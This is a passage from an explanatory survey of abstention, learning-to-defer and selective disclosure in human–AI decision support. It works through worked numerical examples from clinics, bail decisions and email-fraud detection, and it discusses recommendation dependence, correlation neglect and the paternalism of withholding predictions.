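The rule also works when some errors are worse than others. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form, in which the system abstains if the expected loss of its prediction is at least the loss from abstaining. In the clinic example, a needless treatment has a loss of 1, a missed illness has a loss of 4, and abstaining leads to a reliable test with a loss of 0.2. If a patient's risk of illness is p, recommending treatment has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is below 0.2 when p is above 80%. Recommending no treatment has an expected loss of 4p, which is below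 0.2 when p is below 5%. The program should therefore abstain when the risk is from 5% to 80%. This range corresponds to the one in which Pauker and Kassirer would order a further test.

### Error rate and coverage

The cost of an abstention also determines how much coverage is worth giving up for a lower error rate. Suppose a program faces 100 cases. It has a 2% chance of error on 50 of them, 10% on another 30, and 40% on the last 20. If it abstains on the hardest cases first, it can reach these combinations:

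| Coverage | Expected errors | Error rate on answered cases | Total cost if d = 0.2 | Total cost if d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 12% | 12 | 12 |
| 80% | 4 | 5% | 8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2% | 11 | 3.5 |

The program with 50% coverage has the lowest error rate on the cases it answers. But if each abstention carries a penalty of 0.2, its total penalty is almost as high as that of the program that answers everything. An error rate on answered cases therefore means little without the coverage and the penalty for abstaining.

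Balsubramani calls the set of best combinations of error rate and abstention rate a *Pareto frontier*, where a system can reduce its error rate only by abstaining more often. An organization can choose a point on the frontier by setting a penalty for each abstention or by capping the number of abstentions. A clinic might use a cap if it has specialist appointments for only 20 patients in 100. In Balsubramani's setting, the two methods produce the same frontier. In the table, a cap of 20 abstentions leads to the same choice as a penalty of 0.2.

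Chow's rule is optimal if the system knows the true probability of error, but in practice the system has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each possible answer. For example, a program might be right only 75% of the time when it reports 85% confidence in "healthy", yet be well calibrated when it answers "ill". With d = 0.2, a single cut-off of 80% would let through too many wrong "healthy" answers. The clinic could raise the cut-off for "healthy" and keep it at 80% for "ill".

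### When a doctor takes over

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention. That is reasonable if the fallback is a test that works equally well for everyone, but a doctor is better at some cases than at others. Suppose two types of case are equally common. On type A cases, the system is right 70% of the time and the doctor 60%. On type B cases, the system is right 90% of the time and the doctor 97%.

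| Who decides | Case A | Case B | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides both | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| The doctor decides both | 60% | 97% | 78.5% |
| The system abstains where it is less confident | 60% (doctor) | 90% (system) | 75% |
| The system abstains where the doctor is better | 70% (system) | 97% (doctor) | 83.5% |

Having the system abstain when its confidence is low gives a worse result than letting either the system or the doctor decide every case. This is because the doctor receives the cases that doctors find even harder than the system does, and never sees the ones a doctor would almost always get right.

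If the doctor had been right 85% of the time on both kinds of case, the system's confidence would have been a good guide. The system should then hand over case A and keep case B, as it would under Chow's rule with d = 0.15. The confidence rule fails when the doctor's accuracy varies from case to case, particularly when the system and the doctor are less accurate on the same cases.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the team makes the fewest errors if the system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. If taking up the expert's time counts as a loss, the system should add that loss to the expert's probability of error before comparing the two. The doctor's advantage on case B is seven percentage points, so if a consultation counts as more than 0.07 of an error, the system should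 keep that case too. This rule minimizes average loss, but it may hand over far more cases from one group of patients than from another.

### How a system learns to defer

The system isn't given the doctor's accuracy on cases like B. *Learning to defer* is the branch of machine learning that uses past cases to estimate how the expert's accuracy compares with the system's. For each past case, the training data usually contain what the system could observe, the correct answer, and the expert's decision.

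An obvious method is to train two models separately, one to predict the correct answer and one to predict whether the expert will be right. The system defers when the expert seems more likely to be right than the first model. If both models are accurate, this rule is optimal. But Mozannar and Sontag show that the method can fail when the first model is too simple to handle every case, because it is trained without regard to the expert's strengths. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, while the model can only separate the two possible answers with a straight line. If the model is trained on all the cases, one line has to serve both groups and will probably separate the answers well in neither. The team would do better if the model specialized in the smaller group and the expert handled the larger one.

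They therefore train the prediction and the deferral together, by adding "defer" to the list of answers the model can choose. When the expert was wrong on a training case, the model gets credit only for the correct answer. When the expert was right, it gets credit for the correct answer and also for "defer". Training cannot easily minimize the number of team errors directly, so the method minimizes

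−log(score of the correct answer) − log(score of "defer"),

where the second term applies only if the expert was right, and all the scores for a case add up to 1.

In case B, suppose the system's best answer has a 0.90 probability of being right and the expert's has 0.97. In the ideal solution, the best answer scores 0.90/1.97 (about 0.46) and "defer" scores 0.97/1.97 (about 0.49), so the system defers. In case A, the probabilities are 0.70 for the system and 0.60 for the expert. The scores are 0.70/1.60 (about 0.44) and 0.60/1.60 (about 0.38), so the system answers. Within each case, both scores have the same denominator, so the larger score belongs to whoever is more likely to be right. This guarantee, which researchers call *consistency*, assumes unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

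A guarantee that assumes unlimited flexibility may not hold for a simple model. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) recounts how researchers showed in 2023 that Mozannar and Sontag's formula can miss a perfect solution even when the restricted set of models contains one. They proposed a replacement that finds it, but could not establish whether the replacement kept the original guarantee. The 2024 paper looks for a formula with both properties. More recently, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) returned to estimating the probabilities of the answers and the accuracy of each expert separately, this time within a single training objective. Many organizations have a predictor that they do not want to retrain. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) analyses a two-stage version for this situation,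 in which only the deferral rule is learned.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses images that people had labelled to compare a learned deferral rule with a baseline that deferred whenever the classifier's confidence fell below 50%. The learned rule was more accurate and had a lower overall loss. However, the baseline chose among the experts at random, so some of the improvement came from picking better experts rather than better cases to hand over.

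Once a deployed system answers a case without consulting the doctor, the hospital no longer learns what the doctor would have said. It therefore can't tell from its records whether the doctor has improved at those cases or gotten worse from lack of practice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is about experts who change over time.

Even a perfect choice between the machine's answer and the human's can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with a task in which the machine observes one feature and the human another. As a simple version, suppose that each feature is a yes-or-no coin toss and that the two together determine which of four answers is correct. Each party can narrow the four answers to two and then has to guess, so each is right half the time. If both guess "no" for the feature they cannot see, a perfect choice between their answers is right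 75% of the time, while someone who saw both features would always be right.

### The value of showing a prediction

An adviser can avoid this waste by giving its information to the person instead of taking over the decision. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) studies *learning to selectively disclose*, a method in which the human always decides and the system chooses only whether to show support information, such as a prediction.

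For a case with observable features x, let r₀(x) be the average person's expected loss without the information, and r₁(x) the expected loss with it. The value of information is the difference:

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x).

If people are wrong 40% of the time without the prediction and 32% of the time with it, the value of showing it is 8 percentage points. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time on some kind of case, and doctors working without it are right 80% of the time. If the doctors mostly disregard the program and are right 81% of the time when they see its answer, the value of showing the prediction is only 1 point, even though the program is 15 points more accurate than they are alone.

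This value can be negative, unlike the one Amin and colleagues define for an ideal user, because real people may follow bad advice or find good advice confusing.

Giacchetta and colleagues add a budget B, the largest share of cases on which the system may show the information. A budget is natural when the support information is an invasive test or an expensive expert report. Their central theorem states that the best policy shows the information when

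VoI(x) ≥ max(0, q),

where q is the value that only a share B of cases exceed. For example, suppose there are ten equally common kinds of case. In errors avoided per 100 cases, the information is worth 12, 9, 6, 3 and 1 for five of them, and it does harm for the other five. With a budget of 30%, the system should show it for the three most valuable kinds. With a budget of 80%, it should show it for the five kinds where it helps and leave the rest of the budget unspent.

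The theorem holds because the total loss under any policy is the loss with no disclosure minus the total value of the disclosures it makes. Each disclosure uses the same amount of budget, so the system should make the most valuable ones first and stop when the budget runs out or the next one would add no value. The theorem assumes that values vary continuously, which rules out ties at the cut-off.

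### Estimating the value

No one can observe the same person making the same decision for the first time both with and without the prediction. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore treat the value as a causal effect and estimate it by comparing different people on similar cases. They need five assumptions, each of which could fail in a hospital:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Among cases with the same recorded features, whether the person saw the prediction is unrelated to how well they would have done | Doctors open the prediction only for patients who worry them for reasons not in the record |
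| Every kind of case occurs both with and without the prediction | The hospital always shows predictions for emergency patients |
| The recorded loss is the loss under the recorded condition | The log lists a prediction as shown, but the doctor never opened it |
| A decision depends only on what the person saw for that case | Doctors learn from earlier predictions |
| The people in both conditions come from the same population | Only senior doctors have access |

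If all five assumptions hold, the value of showing the prediction for a given kind of case is the average loss among people who did not see it minus the average loss among people who did. Showing predictions at random to randomly chosen doctors would satisfy the first, second and fifth assumptions. The framework also assumes that showing the prediction does not change what the person is judging. That is reasonable for whether an email is fraudulent, but not for whether a patient will survive.

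Their estimator, ClassWise, accounts for people's error rates differing between kinds of case. It estimates the probability of each possible correct answer, multiplies it by the probability that a person gets that kind of case wrong, and adds the results. In an invented example, people miss 30% of fraudulent emails and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate ones. With advice, they miss 20% of the fraudulent emails but flag 25% of the legitimate ones. If an email has a 70% chance of being fraudulent, the expected error is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 24% without advice and 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 21.5% with it, so the system should show the advice. If the chance of fraud is 30%, advice raises the expected error from 16% to 23.5%, so the system should withhold it.

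Estimates of the value will contain errors, and a system that relies on them can do worse than one that never shows anything. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the additional loss is at most

√B̂ × ε − λ × B̂,

where B̂ is the share of cases on which the system shows the information, ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated value, and λ is the cut-off the system uses. The first term is the most that estimation errors can cost on the disclosed cases. The second term appears because every disclosed case had an estimated value of at least λ, so the system has to overestimate by more than λ before a disclosure does harm.

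Suppose the system shows a prediction in a share B̂ = 25% of cases, the typical error ε is 0.10 and the cut-off λ is 0.05. The bound is then 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0375, or at most 3.75 more errors per 100 decisions than with no disclosure. The bound rules out harm only if ε is at most λ√B̂, which is 0.025 here. With a generous budget, the cut-off drops to zero, and the bound rules out harm only if the estimates are perfect. A similar bound limits the shortfall from the best possible policy to √(B* + B̂) × ε, where B* is the share of cases that the best policy would disclose. A hospital cannot calculate either bound directly, because ε depends on true values that nobody observes.

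### Tests on past decisions

Giacchetta and colleagues first tested ClassWise on decisions that people had already made in other experiments. In one dataset, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, some of them with a program's prediction. In the other, participants sorted distorted images into 16 categories, some of them with a short list of categories the program considered possible. The accuracy figures are approximate:

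| Task | Never show | Always show | ClassWise at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 79% | 76% | 81%, with a budget of 30% |
| Images | 77% | 85% | 86%, with a budget of 90% |

On the emails, showing the prediction every time made people less accurate than never showing it, while showing it selectively made them more accurate. A rule that showed the prediction whenever the case looked uncertain never did better than not showing it at all, because the rule measured how hard an email was rather than how much the prediction would help. ClassWise still had the problem that the bound describes, and with budgets of 70% or more, people were slightly less accurate than when they never saw a prediction.

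The gains over the better of the two simple policies are small. The test sets contained 200 emails and 241 images, so a gain of two percentage points on the emails is about four emails, and a gain of one point on the images is two or three images. The image results also take the unaided decisions from one experiment and the aided decisions from another. As a check, Giacchetta and colleagues looked at participants who received a useless list of all 16 categories. These participants were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for unaided participants on the same images, which suggests that the two groups had similar ability.

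Selective disclosure also depends on the lists being informative. When the researchers required the lists to contain the right category 99% of the time instead of 95%, the lists for about a third of the images included all 16 categories, and no policy did clearly better than always showing the list.

### The user studies

They then ran two new experiments, one with 272 participants using the emails and one with 273 using the images. Each participant classified 20 items. Some participants chose when to request help, on up to 6 or 14 items. For the others, ClassWise chose when to provide help, and did so on 6 or 14 of the images and on 5 or 9 of the emails.

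| Task | Limit on help | Accuracy when participants chose | Accuracy when ClassWise chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 6 of 20 | 73% | 75% |
| Images | 14 of 20 | 81% | 84% |
| Emails | 6 of 20 | 82% | 81% |
| Emails | 14 of 20 | 84% | 84% |

Across both limits, ClassWise raised accuracy on the images from 77% to 80% (p = 0.025). On the emails, accuracy was 82% with ClassWise and 83% when participants chose, with no detectable difference between them (p = 0.76).

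Participants did not target their own requests for help well, at least by the policy's estimates. On the images, with the lower limit, 40% of their requests were for items on which ClassWise would have provided help, compared with 30% for random requests. With the higher limit, the figures were 87% and 70%. On the emails, they were 31% and 25% with the lower limit, and 56% and 45% with the higher one.

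Participants also asked for less help than ClassWise gave. On the images they made an average of 3.7 requests when they could make 6, and 6.0 when they could make 14. The instructions encouraged this, because the five most accurate participants won a bonus and ties went to whoever had made fewer requests. Part of ClassWise's advantage on the images may therefore have come from providing more help rather than from choosing better moments. Giacchetta and colleagues say the studies compare the two strategies as a whole and cannot separate these explanations.

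On the emails, participants followed the advice 96% of the time when they had requested it, but only 85% of the time when ClassWise provided it unasked (p < 0.001). On the images, the rates were 93% and 91%, not a significant difference. Participants' lower rate of following unrequested advice on the emails mattered because the advice was rarely wrong on the items for which ClassWise would show it. When the researchers replaced participants' answers with the program's prediction wherever ClassWise had shown it, accuracy on the emails rose from 82% to 85% (p = 0.004). This was still not significantly better than the 83% for participants who chose when to request advice.

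People who request advice may be the ones most inclined to accept it, so the difference does not prove that unrequested advice is less persuasive. But it exposes a weakness in how ClassWise learned its estimates. They came from earlier participants who either saw advice throughout or had no adviser, whereas participants in the new studies saw advice only some of the time. When ClassWise withheld advice, participants saw a message saying that the system had determined that assistance was "not required". Earlier participants who worked without advice saw no such message, so the estimates could not account for any effect it had.

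Neither study included a group that always saw the advice or a group that never did. The studies show that a learned policy for when to give help can match or beat letting people request it themselves, but the evidence that withholding some predictions works better than showing all of them comes from the reanalysis of past decisions.

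## Can withholding a prediction help someone who is free to ignore it?

In the email data that Giacchetta and colleagues reanalysed, people who always saw the program's prediction did worse than people who never saw it, even though they were free to ignore it. This cannot happen to an ideal decision maker, according to a theorem the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s.

The theorem applies when someone could produce a second source of information from a first by discarding detail or adding random noise. A person who reads the information correctly does at least as well with the first source, whatever decision they face, because they could always recreate the second and act on that. Having no information is the extreme case of discarding detail, so extra information never leaves this person worse off.

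Reading the information correctly is demanding, because the person has to know how common the event is, how reliable the signal is and how it relates to what they already know, and then revise their probabilities by Bayes' law. For the theorem to hold, we must also judge the result by the person's own losses, and receiving the information must not change those losses. The theorem covers only one person deciding alone, and giving information to many people at once can leave all of them worse off.

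*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) considers people whose beliefs distort the correct ones in a fixed way. It proves that Bayes' law is the only such rule under which more information never hurts and can always help in some decision. So if someone distorts beliefs in this way, however slightly, and can still make use of every improvement in the information, there is some decision in which they would do better with less. The theorem doesn't show that such decisions are common, or that an adviser could recognize one.

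### Silence as a third message

Abstention can also help an ideal decision maker when it adds information. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives an example in which a program observes a number M and a person observes a number H. Each number is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and neither carries information about the other. The outcome is bad if H + M is at least 1 and good otherwise. The person chooses between a safe action, which is right if the outcome is bad, and a risky action, which is right if it is good. A judge deciding whether to jail or release a defendant faces this kind of choice. Suppose that either mistake counts as a loss of 1.

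Without an adviser, a person with H = 0.3 knows that the outcome is bad if M is at least 0.7, which has a 30% chance of happening. The best rule is to take the risky action when H is below 1/2. The chance of a mistake is then the smaller of H and 1 − H, which averages 1/4.

Now suppose the program recommends the risky action when M is at most 1/2 and the safe action otherwise. After a "risky" recommendation, the person knows that M is between 0 and 1/2, so the correct cut-off for H, which is 1 − M, is between 1/2 and 1. The person's best guess is the midpoint, 3/4, and they make a mistake whenever H falls between 3/4 and the correct cut-off. A random point in an interval is, on average, a quarter of the interval's length from the midpoint, so the chance of a mistake is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The chance is the same after a "safe" recommendation.

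If the program can also answer "don't know", it should do so when M is between 1/3 and 2/3. Each of the three messages then narrows the correct cut-off to an interval of length 1/3, and the person errs in 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 of cases.

This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, because a person who hears "don't know" learns that M is in the middle. The label "medium risk" would have worked just as well. If the program reported M, the person would never make a mistake. Withholding M in the middle third would remove information and cause mistakes in 1/12 of those cases, or 1/36 of all cases. Silence can therefore help an ideal decision maker when it replaces a forced recommendation, but not when it replaces a full report.

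### The fear of overruling a recommendation

Real decision makers may have another reason to prefer no recommendation. *Recommendation dependence* makes a person more reluctant to err against a recommendation than the information in it justifies. McLaughlin and Spiess represent this as an additional loss, Δ, that the person feels if they take the risky action against a "safe" recommendation and the outcome is bad. The loss affects the person's choice, but the designer doesn't count it when measuring welfare.

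In the clinic, treating is the safe action and leaving the patient untreated is the risky one. The doctor's threshold for treatment was 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. Once the program recommends treatment, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4 + Δ), which is about 11% if Δ is 4. Suppose the doctor would have put a patient's risk at 14%, and correctly raises that to 16% after seeing the recommendation. Leaving the patient untreated is still better, with an expected loss of 0.64 against 0.84 for treatment. But 16% is above the new threshold, so the doctor treats the patient. This is a worse decision than the doctor would have made without the recommendation, even though the information was true and the doctor interpreted it correctly.

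McLaughlin and Spiess explain this penalty partly by institutional pressure. A doctor whose patient comes to harm has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, which is harder after overruling a recommendation. This pressure is often stronger in one direction, since an unnecessary test rarely leads to a lawsuit, and nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They also derive the penalty from prospect theory, in which people feel losses relative to a reference point more strongly than gains. If the recommended action sets the reference point and losses count twice as much as gains, Δ equals the ordinary loss from the mistake, which is the 4 used above for a missed illness. As evidence, they cite Albright (2023), who found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks in bail decisions. That makes recommendation dependence plausible, but McLaughlin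 and Spiess don't estimate Δ in any real setting.

In the first example, the person fears the penalty so much that they always obey a "safe" recommendation unless they are certain it is wrong. Every good outcome after "safe" is then a mistake, so the error rate after that message is half the interval's length instead of a quarter. The following figures use the best cut-offs for each case.

| What the program can send | Error rate with no penalty | Error rate with an unlimited penalty |
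|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% |
| "Risky" or "safe" | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| "Risky", "safe" or "don't know" | 8.3% | 10% |
| M itself | 0% | 0% |

Adding "don't know" lowers the error rate by 6.7 points in the right-hand column and by 4.2 points in the other. When the penalty is unlimited, a program with two messages should recommend the safe action only if M is above 2/3, and a program with three messages only if M is above 0.8. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that, when recommendation dependence is weak and some regularity conditions hold, the designer should make less use of the recommendation that people follow too readily. The bottom row stays at zero because a person who sees M knows the outcome for certain and has no reason to fear a mistake.

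### Withholding an uncertain score

In the second example, the outcome is uncertain even to someone who knows both M and H. The probability of a bad outcome is (M + H)/2. The program shows a risk score based on M alone, which ranges from 25% to 75%, and the person can work out M from it. Both mistakes again carry a loss of 1, so the risky action is the better choice when M + H is below 1.

The program makes no recommendation here, but a score above 50% implies that the person should play it safe. Suppose they face an extra penalty of 0.5 if they take the risky action against that implied recommendation and turn out to be wrong. Their risk threshold then falls from 50% to 1/(2 + 0.5) = 40%. They now take the risky action only when M + H is below 0.8, so for every M above 1/2 the cut-off for H is 0.2 lower than it should be.

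The cost of this shift is easy to calculate. If M + H is 0.9, the risk is 45%. The safe action is wrong 55% of the time and the risky action 45%, so playing it safe adds 0.1 to the expected loss. Over the range of H where the person chooses wrongly, the added loss runs from 0 to 0.2 and averages 0.1. The range is 0.2 wide, so the shift costs 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for each value of M from 1/2 to 0.8. Above 0.8 it costs less, because H cannot fall below zero. The total is

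0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2³/6 ≈ 0.0073.

Now let the program withhold the score whenever M is within e of 1/2. A person who sees no score infers that M is near 1/2 and the program's estimate near 50%, which recommends neither action. This removes the distortion for values of M between 1/2 and 1/2 + e, and saves 0.02e. But the person has to use the same cut-off, H = 1/2, for every withheld case, when the correct cut-off is 1 − M. If M is a distance x from 1/2, that mistake costs x²/2 on average. Adding this up on both sides of 1/2, from x = 0 to x = e, gives e³/3. The net saving is

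0.02e − e³/3,

which is largest when e² = 0.02, so the best e is about 0.14. The saving is then about 0.0019, roughly a quarter of the excess loss of 0.0073.

A stronger penalty makes withholding a prediction more valuable, but raising the penalty above 2 has no further effect. At a penalty of 2 or more, the person's risk threshold is at most 25%, and the risk is always higher than that when the score exceeds 50%. The person therefore chooses the safe option whenever the score exceeds 50%.

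| | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no program | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Error rate with every score shown | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Best range of scores to withhold | 43% to 57% | 40% to 60% |
| Share of cases withheld | 28% | 41% |
| Error rate with those scores withheld | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| Error rate if the penalty disappeared and every score was shown | 33.3% | 33.3% |

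With the smaller penalty, the program has to withhold its score in 28% of cases to prevent about two mistakes per 1,000. With the larger penalty, withholding scores prevents about 14 per 1,000 and removes two-thirds of the excess loss. In both columns, people do better when they see every score than when they have no program. McLaughlin and Spiess prove, however, that in some settings every possible recommendation policy is worse than no recommendation.

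### How people must read the silence

Half of the scores the program withholds in this example are below 50%, where there was no distortion to remove. The program has to withhold them anyway, because if it withheld only scores above 50%, people would infer from a missing score that the risk was above 50% and would feel the same pressure to play it safe.

The calculation assumes that people treat a missing score as equal to the average risk of the withheld cases. For example, suppose a clinic's average risk is 30% and its threshold for treatment is 20%. If the program withheld every score, a doctor who made this assumption would still take a missing score as a recommendation to treat. McLaughlin and Spiess note that one could instead assume that a missing score never acts as a recommendation, but they consider that unrealistic when a missing score is a sign of particularly high or low risk.

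McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that selective silence can achieve what they call human–machine complementarity. If "don't know" carries no penalty, some policy with three messages does at least as well as the better of the program alone and the person alone. The designer can achieve this by choosing whichever of two simple policies has the lower loss. The first always answers "don't know", which leaves the person to decide as they would without the program. The second always recommends what the program would do itself. The person then overrules it only when they expect the gain to exceed the penalty, so overruling doesn't make things worse on average. The result doesn't guarantee an improvement over the better party, and it assumes that the person judges correctly when to overrule.

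For risk scores, the guarantee depends on two conditions. Withholding scores in a range around the decision threshold can do as well as the program alone if a score exactly at the threshold creates no pressure either way. It can do as well as the person alone if the average risk creates no pressure either way. The clinic with the 30% average does not meet the second condition.

An online hiring experiment in the later paper by McLaughlin and Spiess gives some support to the broader idea. Participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from different recommendation algorithms. They did best with an algorithm built on the assumption that people take advice only when they are uncertain, and those who used it did better than unaided people and better than any of the algorithms alone. This result supports designing recommendations around how people respond, but it is only indirect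 evidence for withholding them. The paper also distinguishes what a person decides when the program gives no recommendation from what they would have decided if the program had never existed, since a person may put more effort into a case that the program has left to them.

Some people may draw no conclusion from silence. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study programs that select a few facts about a case for a person to read. A *sophisticated* reader considers why the program selected those facts, whereas a *naive* reader takes them at face value and fills in the rest from general knowledge. In the first example with an unlimited penalty, the program answered "don't know" when M was between 0.4 and 0.8. A sophisticated person responds by lowering the cut-off for H to 0.4. A naive person keeps it at 0.5, and the overall error rate rises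 from 10% to 11%. The difference is small in this example, but Guo and Spiess prove that a selection policy designed for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones. They recommend designing for naive readers, for whom the best policy is also much easier to compute.

They also find that naive readers can do better with less information. In a simulation using records of about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, a naive reader had a lower loss with ten well-chosen features than with all 43 features other than the price. In their model, however, the program has the complete record before it selects, so it can pick facts that lead a naive reader close to the truth. An adviser that is uncertain about the answer would gain less from such selection.

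### Overreaction and double-counting

Misreading can make information harmful even when the person feels no pressure to comply. Whitmeyer gives the example of a gamble that pays 20 if an event occurs and loses 30 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking only if the probability is above 60%. The probability starts at 50%, and a test either rules the event out or raises its probability to about 56%. A person who reads the result correctly never gambles, so they neither gain nor lose. A person who overreacts to a positive result and takes the probability to be 62.5% gambles and loses an average of about 1.7 over all results of the test, when they would have lost nothing without it.

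Underreaction is less dangerous, because people whose beliefs move in the right direction but not far enough are never worse off with information than with none, a result Whitmeyer attributes to Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023). More detailed information can still leave them worse off than less detailed information. Suppose the same gamble comes with a test that has three equally likely results, indicating probabilities of 0%, 62.5% and 87.5%. A person who moves only halfway from 50% to the correct figure gambles only after the highest result and gains about 4.6 on average. If the test merged the two higher results into one of 75%, the person would gamble after that result and gain 5 on average. Underreaction can therefore justify a coarser score, but only overreaction can justify withholding an informative score entirely.

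A common way to overreact is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of an illness, and an abnormal blood test doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. The program uses the same blood test and reports an elevated risk only because of that result. If the doctor treats the report as a second piece of evidence and doubles the odds again, the estimate becomes 4:9, or about 31%. The doctor then treats a patient whose true risk is below the 20% threshold for treatment.

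Amin and colleagues call this *correlation neglect* and calculate when it makes a program harmful. The person has to estimate a number, such as the severity of a disease, and the loss is the squared error. *Precision* is one divided by the variance of a signal's error. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's own evidence and τ_A that of the program's estimate, and let T be the sum of the three. The *overlap* λ is the share of the program's evidence that the person already has. The person's expected loss without the program is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). With the program, a person who treats all its evidence as new has an expected loss of

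1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term would be the whole loss if the person were right that none of the evidence overlapped. The second is the additional loss caused by the overlap.

Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, and the program is weak, with a precision of 1/3. It draws on three pieces of evidence, two of which the person has already used, so λ is 2/3. The person's loss is 0.500 without the program and 0.510 with it. Someone who allowed for the overlap could have lowered the loss to 0.489. The program's estimate could therefore have reduced the loss by about 0.011, but double-counting the shared evidence added about 0.021.

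When the overlap is below one half, the program always helps, even if the person double-counts. Above one half, it helps only if its precision exceeds

(τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1),

which is 2/3 in the example. The designer should withhold a program weaker than that. A stronger one adds enough new evidence to make up for the double-counting, and with a precision of 1, it lowers the person's loss to 0.481. But beyond a precision of about 1.1, the program alone would do better than the person using it, and withholding its estimate from the person would be the wrong remedy.

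Amin and colleagues treat the overlap as a property of a whole field, so their rule is about whether to offer the program there at all. A clinic could apply the rule separately to each illness and withhold predictions where the program mostly repeats what doctors already learn from tests. The clinic would need to know how much evidence the program and the doctors share, but they leave measuring that in real settings to later research.

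### Different goals

So far the adviser and the decision maker have wanted the same result, apart from the penalty for overruling. Suppose instead that a doctor considers a needless treatment as bad as a missed illness, and so treats only patients whose risk is above 50%, while the patients would want treatment at any risk above 20%. The program identifies two equally common groups of patients, with risks of 30% and 80%. If it reports both figures, the doctor treats only the second group. If it reports only that a patient is in one of the two groups, but not which one, the doctor infers an average risk of 55% and treats everyone. The patients' threshold implies that a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless treatment. If we count these losses as 4 and 1, withholding the figures reduces the average loss from 0.70 to 0.45.

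Economists call this strategy *Bayesian persuasion*. It works on a doctor who reasons without mistakes, and it doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the doctor is worse off by their own standard. When both errors count equally, the average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Someone selling the treatment could use the same method on a doctor whose 50% threshold was correct. Guo and Spiess similarly point out that a program that shows only true facts from a patient's file can still mislead through its choice of facts.

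Silence can also be harmful when the adviser and the decision maker have different goals. McLaughlin and Spiess note that recommendation dependence may improve decisions from the designer's point of view when the two disagree about how serious each kind of mistake is. If the same doctor also faces a penalty of 3 for missing an illness after a recommendation to treat, the doctor's threshold falls to 1/(1 + 1 + 3) = 20%, which is the right threshold for the patients. A program that stayed silent to spare the doctor this pressure would harm the patients with risks between 20% and 50%.

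### Paternalism and the alternatives

Withholding a prediction for someone's own good is paternalistic. Whitmeyer distinguishes judging a person's decisions by the correct probabilities, which he calls paternalistic evaluation, from judging them by the person's own beliefs. By their own beliefs, people are never worse off with some information than with none, because they change their action only when they expect to gain from it. The gambler who overreacted would not have wanted the test withheld. To justify withholding it, the adviser has to claim to know better than the gambler how to interpret the result.

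Withholding a prediction is easier to defend when a third party would suffer if the decision maker misread it. A patient has no reason to accept a needless operation so that the surgeon can see every score. The objection to withholding is much stronger when the decision maker is also the person affected, as when patients read their own risk scores. Someone may also want to know a risk for reasons unrelated to the decision, which none of these models include.

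Withholding also harms people who would have used the score well. In the second example, with a penalty of 0.5 and the best range withheld, a person who fears the penalty gains 0.0019 on average, while a person who doesn't fear it loses 0.0009. If the program treats everyone alike, the policy helps on average only if more than a third of its users fear the penalty. A designer who knew that fewer did could withhold a narrower range, which would reduce both the loss and the benefit.

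Addressing the cause would often help more than withholding the prediction. If a hospital could remove the 0.5 penalty, perhaps by reviewing bad outcomes in the same way whether or not the doctor had followed the program, it would recover the whole excess loss of 0.0073, almost four times what withholding recovers. It could also keep the scores but remove explicit recommendations, since McLaughlin and Spiess's results imply that once a doctor sees the full score, an added recommendation can only distort the decision. Or it could show the score after the doctor has made a provisional judgment. In studies by Green and Chen (2019) and by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), which McLaughlin and Spiess cite, people followed recommendations less closely when they saw them at that point than when they saw them at the start.

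To reduce double-counting, Amin and colleagues suggest training people to recognize shared evidence, designing interfaces that separate new information from what the person already knows, and training algorithms to predict what people miss. Guo and Spiess cite Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), who found that people weighed an algorithm's advice less naively when shown which features it uses. In the blood-test example, a note that the score rests mainly on that test might stop the doctor from counting the test twice, and the doctor would still have the score.

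Practice with an algorithm may also help, and it can be combined with withholding some predictions. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which people learned through repeated use of an algorithm, and the algorithm did better when it didn't always give a recommendation. In an experiment on fact-checking, however, full disclosure worked better.

Neither McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) nor Amin and colleagues accompanied their model with an experiment comparing withholding a prediction with these alternatives. Until someone runs one, an adviser has better reason to show a prediction and improve how it is presented than to withhold it. The case for withholding is strongest when the hospital cannot remove the pressure, as with malpractice law, and when the score is so close to the threshold that the doctor loses little by not seeing it.

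## What do people do when they are told that the system has abstained?

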